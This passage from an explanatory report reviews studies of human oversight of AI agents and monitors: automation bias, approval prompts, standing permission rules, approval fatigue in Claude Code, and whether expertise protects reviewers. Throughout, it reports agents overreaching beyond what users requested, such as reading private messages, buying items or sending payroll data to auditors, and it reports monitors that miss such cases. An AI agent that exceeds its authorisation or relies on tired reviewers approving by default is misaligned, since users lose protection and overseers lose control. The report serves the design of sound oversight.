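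The aid still raised overall accuracy, because students with it gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. If those rates held, the aid would make people less accurate overall once it failed on more than about one event in five.

On average, students thought the aid gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid was not why they followed it. Article 14's requirement that operators be able to stay aware of automation bias may therefore achieve little by itself. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66), although this correlation comes from only 39 people and doesn't show cause.

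Trained pilots behaved similarly in a simulator study that Aviation Today describes. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

The missed events are as relevant to a console as the wrong instructions. The students could have caught these events by checking a gauge on the same screen. An operator whose queue contains only the actions the monitor flagged has no such gauge, so she can't notice what the monitor missed, however carefully she works.

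### One click to accept, a written reason to override

A console can also steer people by making one choice harder than the other. RadarFirst, a company that sells AI governance software, describes a product that recommends controls, such as bias tests or extra logging, for risky AI models. Users can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a justification to override it. The company's own description includes no figures on how often users override recommendations.

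A small model shows how the extra effort could change decisions. Suppose that an operator has already checked a case and thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability *q*. A right decision is worth *B* more to her than a wrong one, and writing the justification costs her effort *k*. Overriding is worthwhile when:

(2*q* − 1)·*B* > *k*, or *q* > ½ + *k*/(2*B*)

If overriding takes no extra effort, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If justifying an override takes effort worth 40% of *B*, she overrides only when she is more than 70% sure the recommendation is wrong, so she accepts one that she thinks has a 60% chance of being wrong.

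Firms reasonably ask for justifications because they want to know why someone skipped a safety control. But this design makes the recommendation harder to reject, whether or not it is the cautious choice. If the monitor wrongly recommends "Allow" for the email with the salaries tab, the operator has to write a paragraph to stop the leak.

It would be safer to attach the effort to irreversible actions, whatever the monitor recommends, as in the rules for cognitive forcing described earlier.

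Unequal effort also distorts the record. The log will contain a reason for every override but only a timestamp for every acceptance, so an auditor can examine why people disagreed with the AI but not why they agreed. Asking for a short reason on a random sample of acceptances would let the auditor compare the two.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

An approval prompt can mislead people without recommending anything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it built from the raw invoice rows. Nothing in the request reveals the problem, since the user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is ordinary.

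Their remedy is a prompt based on four principles. The right-hand column applies each one to the held email.

| Principle | What the prompt might show |
|---|---|
| Restate what the user asked for, word for word | "Send the auditors the supplier prices only." |
| Show the exact action that will run, taken from the system's records | The email tool, the spreadsheet's file name and the auditors' address |
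| State the combined effect of this action and the steps before it | "The second tab was copied from the payroll file. Sending this spreadsheet would give staff salaries to the auditors." |
| Let the reader check every claim, and show missing evidence as missing | Links to the log entries for the copy and the attachment |

The third principle produces what may be called a consequence statement. It describes the action's effect but does not indicate whether the action breaks the user's rules, so it is more like an evidence-only display than a recommended action.

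Hossain and colleagues tested the prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Each person saw one of four prompts and judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them unsafe. The last column shows the index of discernment from the first section, where *f* is the share of safe requests approved and *g* is the share of unsafe requests approved.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Discernment |
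|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.26 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.45 |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.60 |
| The same facts, organised around a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.77 |

As the prompts improved, volunteers became somewhat more willing to refuse, but they also became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The largest part of the gain came from giving them the facts. They approved unsafe requests more than half the time when they saw only a short description, and about a third of the time when they saw the full log.

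The evidence for the last step is weaker. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the statement may have made no difference. Safe approvals fell by less, and that estimate was just as uncertain. There was clearer evidence that people decided faster, by about five seconds per decision.

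The statement didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and seven of 30 with the statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

Every consequence statement in the study was correct, so the results don't show what happens when one is wrong. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but mistaken summary could cause the automation bias they want to prevent, and they call for a study with deliberately wrong statements. Skitka's experiment gives reason to worry, because students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they had correct gauges in front of them.

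A separate test suggests how often statements might fail. The software that traces where each file came from detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it couldn't tell for six. If people approved all 13 undetected violations and otherwise behaved as the volunteers did, they would approve about 32% of unsafe requests, the same rate as with the plain log. Flagging the six unclear cases as unclear would lower that rate somewhat.

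The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. Blocking reduced the number of test runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues conclude that software should decide the cases it can, and that people are most useful when the software reports missing evidence.

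### Ten thousand requests

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which is far more than most firms would see. Suppose instead that an agent makes 10,000 requests and that 1% of them, or 100, are unsafe. If people approved and refused at the same rates as in the study, the four prompts would produce these results:

| Prompt | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions refused | Review time | Right decisions |
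|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55 | 825 | 45 hours | 91.2% |
| Exact details | 43 | 990 | 65 hours | 89.7% |
| Full log | 33 | 1,240 | 107 hours | 87.3% |
| Consequence statement | 24 | 1,400 | 92 hours | 85.7% |

The prompt that let through the fewest unsafe actions had the highest accuracy in the study, but it has the lowest here because 99% of requests are safe. An operator who approved every request without reading it would be right 99% of the time. The consequence statement gives higher accuracy than the short description only if more than about 16% of requests are unsafe.

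Moving from the short description to the consequence statement stops 31 more unsafe actions. It also causes about 580 more wrongful refusals and takes 47 more hours. That is about 19 wrongful refusals and an hour and a half of someone's time for each extra unsafe action stopped.

A firm could reduce this burden by asking about fewer actions. Suppose that rules based on logged facts, such as whether an action is reversible, select 500 of the 10,000 requests, including 80 of the 100 unsafe ones. The other requests run without a prompt. If the console shows the consequence statement for those 500, about 39 unsafe actions get through, the operator wrongly refuses about 60 safe ones, and the review takes less than five hours. All three figures are lower than when the console shows a short description for all 10,000 requests. The figure of 80 is invented, but the rules would need to select only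 about 60 of the unsafe actions to let fewer through than the short description does.

The time estimates multiply the median decision time by the number of requests, so a few slow decisions would make the real totals longer. The refusal estimates are more uncertain because they assume people would keep refusing at the study's rates even if 99 requests in 100 were safe. People would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds, so the table may overstate how many safe actions they would refuse and understate how many unsafe ones they would approve.

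### Rules that people set in advance

Standing rules can also reduce the number of prompts. A user decides once what the agent may spend, send or delete, and software applies the decision to each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect people better than approving actions one at a time.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third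 group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
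| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than people with the AI reviewer, but only the larger gap remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group late in recruitment, which weakens the random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

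The rules did little because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Most overreach therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, only 15 did so automatically under an "allow" rule. The categories partly explain why people chose "ask", since a "never" on spending would also have blocked the airport ride. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for reading private information, which was never necessary for the tasks.

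It isn't clear why people with standing rules approved more of what they saw, and Yan did not ask for their reasons. They may have assumed that anything that reached them was acceptable because they had written the rules. All three groups felt about equally in control, so that feeling is a poor measure of protection.

The AI reviewer correctly referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. A better reviewer could not have lowered this rate unless it had the authority to block actions itself.

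Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller may welcome. The pattern remains when that action is left out. People approved 32% of the overreach they saw when every action needed their approval, 40% with the AI reviewer and 61% with standing rules.

Neither Yan's prompts nor those of Hossain and colleagues recommended an answer, so the experiments measure how often people approve unsafe or unrequested actions when nothing on the screen suggests that they should. A wrong "Allow" recommendation could lead people to approve more of these actions, but neither experiment tested one.

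### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company says frequent prompting leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

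A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them.

To find out whether people were still reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the average rate, people would approve 86 of the 100 unsafe actions in the example of 10,000 requests.

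The same company's auto mode, in which an AI model reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have refused about 16. In this test, adding an ordinary human reviewer to the automated one would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

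These results need some caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product and published them when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who didn't, so the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue but doesn't come from a controlled test of it.

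Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company released a preview of auto mode on 24 March and made it available to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, though users who had already chosen another default could keep their choice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An earlier Anthropic article reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised.

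Claude Code's users also write standing rules, and many of them, tired of prompts, allow far too much in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who ran it from the command line had created a rule that allowed some commands without a prompt. Nearly all of these rules were so broad that the agent could run almost anything. Yan's participants made the opposite mistake of leaving most decisions open and then approving what they saw.

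People object more often when the agent shows them a plan than when it asks them to approve a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Many of those objections probably concern the design of the software, not its safety. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with dozens of small ones.

### What developers say they read

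Two surveys from late 2026 asked developers about their own habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the figure ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

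Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a careful code review may not reveal what the developer approved.

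Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more quickly, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review requests less closely, and they did not compensate with other safeguards.

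For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of working faster.

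Both surveys are self-reported, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. Even so, the answers suggest that developers check some requests more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. A console that shows every request in the same box with the same two buttons makes it harder to spot the ones that deserve a closer look.

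Researchers disagree about what a system should learn from repeated approvals. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, the system could offer a rule that allows that recipient in future. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. In that case, the rule would give permanent permission based on approvals the user gave out of fatigue. A firm could reduce this risk by offering a rule only when another record, such as an entry in the supplier register, supports it, and by first showing the user which past requests the rule would have allowed.

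## Does expertise protect operators from over-trusting AI?

Role-based consoles give novices a short summary and experts the full record. Their designers assume that experts will use the extra detail to catch errors and that novices couldn't. Whether this is right depends partly on what counts as expertise, because three kinds of knowledge could help with the held email:

| Kind of knowledge | Who might have it | What it would help her notice |
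|---|---|---|
| The domain | The procurement officer | The address belongs to the auditors, who asked only for prices |
| AI in general | The engineer | A language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong score |
| This particular tool | Anyone who has used the monitor for months | The monitor reads only the first tab of a spreadsheet |

A person may have one of these kinds of expertise without the others. Most studies compare people by job or years of experience, so their findings apply mainly to the first kind.

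### Trained tutors and everyone else

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups read a guide to effective praise, which credits a student's effort rather than ability, and then judged whether messages from tutors met that standard. They saw advice from GPT-4, which was right on 16 of every 20 messages.

Each person judged 20 messages with each of five interfaces. The table's no-AI row shows how often people made mistakes on the same kinds of message without advice.

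| What people saw | Accuracy (tutors / others) | Mistakes when the AI was wrong (tutors / others) | Mistakes when the AI was right (tutors / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% / 71.4% | 51.6% / 53.6% | 25.1% / 22.3% |
| AI's verdict | 70.3% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% |
| Verdict and written reason | 72.6% / 74.8% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 70.7% / 76.2% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% |
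| Verdict, reason and highlights | 72.9% / 76.8% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% |

Tutors followed less of the AI's wrong advice than other participants did, but they also rejected more of its right advice. Because the AI was usually right, tutors were less accurate overall. When participants saw only the AI's verdict, the index of discernment was about 0.41 for tutors and 0.42 for everyone else, so tutors were no better at telling good advice from bad, just less willing to agree. If these rates held, tutors would be more accurate than the others only with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time.

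Chen and colleagues interpret this as experts relying on AI too little. But without AI, the tutors did no better than the others, so the experiment gives no sign that they were experts at this task. The tutors were also younger (22 on average, compared with 39 for the others), which may account for some of the difference.

In both groups, written reasons led people to follow more of the advice, both right and wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The tutors, who were the "experts", also spent about 10 seconds on a message with a written reason, compared with 6 seconds when they saw only the verdict.

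### What twenty people can show

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of expertise, knowledge of machine learning. Ten experts and ten novices used DashAI, software for building prediction models without programming, to produce three kinds of explanation. Two showed which inputs mattered to a model overall, and one broke down a single prediction.

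Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts did, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Experts were more critical of how complete and detailed the explanations were. Half of each group produced the explanations one at a time and half produced them all together, and satisfaction did not differ significantly between these arrangements (p = 0.38).

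A study this small can reveal problems with an interface. For example, four of the 20 failed to produce and interpret the explanation of a single prediction, which is a good reason to look at that screen again. But the study can't measure the failure rate precisely, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. It is also too small for most comparisons between groups. Even if nine of ten experts and only five of ten novices had caught a planted error, the difference would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.14).

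Abarca and colleagues measured whether people could use the explanations and how they felt about them, but didn't plant any errors. The study's only support for giving experts more detail is that experts wanted it.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medicine has better evidence on professionals, because doctors have years of training and researchers can often establish the right diagnosis. Concern about wrong advice predates language models. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites research, including a 2021 study of clinical decision aids by Gaube and others, showing that wrong automated advice can lead clinicians to abandon correct decisions.

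The 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that expertise protects radiologists only late in their careers. Wrong AI suggestions hurt very experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones, but moderately experienced radiologists were nearly as vulnerable as beginners. The moderately experienced group's accuracy was 81.3% when the AI's suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The groups were small, so the exact gaps are uncertain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

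Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran much larger experiments. In one, 623 members of the public judged from photographs which moles were melanomas, a kind of skin cancer. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs each person saw.

| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
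|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map of the important areas as well | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs as well | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| AI-written explanation as well | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The AI-written explanations rarely contained made-up details, but novices can often confirm the facts in an explanation without being able to judge whether they support its conclusion. For example, one explanation described an unusual but non-cancerous mole as asymmetric. Anyone could check this against the photograph, and asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, but a person without medical training may not know that some harmless moles are asymmetric too.

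Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation.

This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. If they did about as well on the photographs that the AI got wrong, bad advice could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points, about half the drop in the public's accuracy. Some physicians may have swapped one wrong answer for another, which would not have changed their accuracy.

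A comparison with 320 medical students is fairer, because they did the same task as the physicians. The students were noticeably more likely than the physicians to defer to wrong advice, according to Columbia DBMI. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who deferred most were those who performed worst without AI. Both findings suggest that skill at the task itself gives some protection against over-trust.

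The physicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, and AI-written explanations improved their accuracy the least of all the displays. They also deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before giving their own, especially if it came with an AI-written explanation. A console that shows operators a detailed explanation first because they are experts could therefore weaken the independent judgement that makes them useful.

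Explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists were more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. Their gains showed almost no correlation with experience (−0.08 among 61 dermatologists). With a sample that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2, so the result rules out a strong link but not a modest one.

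### When the evidence seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues tested whether sources help doctors spot an AI's mistakes. The participants were 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, at least 20 of whom had ten or more years of experience after their specialist training. Each physician got 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, said whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

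With the AI, physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy improved by similar amounts at every level of experience.

The danger appeared when physicians thought that a passage supported the AI's answer:

| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
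| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were good at resisting wrong advice when its sources looked weak, but they abandoned about two-thirds of their correct answers when the sources looked convincing. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to prove an answer when it only covers the same topic.

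The passages may not have changed the physicians' minds. Physicians rated them after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to believe the AI may have read them more generously. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions. Still, the result is reason for caution about displays that show evidence alongside a verdict. If the console shows "confidential data leak" with a policy that forbids sending prices to competitors, an experienced procurement officer may accept the verdict even though the recipient is the auditor.

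### How skill wears away

An operator who starts out as an expert may not remain one. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" is the classic account of this problem. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand, while their successors would never have the chance to learn that way. A firm's oversight could therefore work well for years and then get worse as its first operators left. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

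According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, people who start out using agents may never develop the skills to become experts at the tasks they hand over. A practice session might restore an experienced operator's skill, but a novice who has only ever approved an agent's purchases will need to learn purchasing from scratch.

The best-known recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during the procedure. They counted only colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres adopted the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

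The drop of six percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it matters because missed adenomas can become cancers. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload between the two periods could have contributed to the drop. The study also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or just looked less carefully when the AI was off, or whether the effect lasted.

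A firm could look for the same problem with planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, it would need about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after. An operator who sees one a week would take about three years to see all 160. A team of ten, each seeing one a week, would take 16 weeks, so a firm is more likely to detect lost skill in a team than in one person.

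### What training achieves

Several randomised trials have tested doctors trained to use AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for one in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports its results. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference works. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

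Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with the original ones. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. The effect on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large as these differences, since both groups had the same recommendations for the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, although they didn't have to.

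The physicians in the trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

General warnings probably reduce over-trust less than a course does. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the cockpit aid's wrong instructions even after hearing that it could be wrong. An operator who gets only a general warning also doesn't know which alert to doubt.

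*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more specific kind of warning on 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

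This is encouraging, but the trial may overstate how well the ratings would work on a model's own mistakes. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models weren't especially likely to share them. Language models may share more of the mistakes they make naturally, in which case the light would be green when the operator needed a warning. The trial also combined general accuracy figures with specific ratings, so designers can't tell which of them helped.

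Practice on known AI errors is a promising idea that these trials didn't test. Chen and colleagues instead gave everyone correct advice on the first five messages in each condition, so that people wouldn't lose confidence in the AI. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. Participants in both studies first saw the AI's mistakes after a run of successes, as a new operator would with a monitor that is usually right.

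A firm could instead begin an operator's training with mistakes its own monitor has made, mixed with correct alerts so that she doesn't learn to reject everything. For the held email, she would see one case where the monitor had no list of approved recipients and another where it missed the second tab. This would teach her about the particular tool, which a general course on AI can't do. The firm would need to update the lessons whenever it changed the monitor.

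Operators also need to see their own results, because they may not be able to tell when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy hadn't changed did. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but their ratings didn't distinguish those it had helped from those it had misled.

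Feedback helped people recognise an unhelpful adviser in experiments by Jones and colleagues. A console's feedback should separate wrong advice that the operator followed from right advice that she rejected, and group both by type of alert. She can learn what to check next time from "You missed four of five hidden spreadsheet tabs", but not from an overall score of 92%.

### A different task for novices

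Little evidence supports choosing a display based on an operator's job title. A firm would do better to test operators with planted errors and let them make decisions on the kinds of alert where they caught those errors.

Novices should probably get a different task, not just less information. A short AI-written summary may be the worst display for them, because they have to judge its conclusion without seeing the records behind it. Zewe reports that non-experts in the dermatology experiments found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

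For the held email, the console could ask a novice questions with definite answers, such as whether the address is in the supplier register, whether the spreadsheet has more than one tab, and whether anyone asked for the file. The firm would set rules for which answers send the email to a specialist. The novice would not have to judge whether a second tab is a problem, which is the kind of inference that misled people about the asymmetric mole.

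Specialists' time would limit this arrangement. If one in five of the forty alerts needed a specialist and each took her four minutes, she would spend about half an hour on them. Novices who only check facts would also learn little about judging a case. They could practise by judging closed cases and comparing their decisions with the specialist's, though none of these studies has tested that.

Specialists should see the underlying records first and write down their own view before they see the AI's. The AI could then suggest possibilities they haven't considered, an approach Zewe describes for medical diagnosis. If the procurement officer decides the email is a legitimate message to the auditors, the console could display a prompt to check whether the attachment contains anything the auditors didn't request. This would be a better use of the AI than a longer argument for "Block".

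A specialist also needs a way to pass on the parts of a case that she doesn't know well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that experts are especially likely to over-rely on AI just outside their own field. The procurement officer may know every supplier but not know who is allowed to see the payroll file. Her console should let her send that question to someone in payroll while the email stays on hold.
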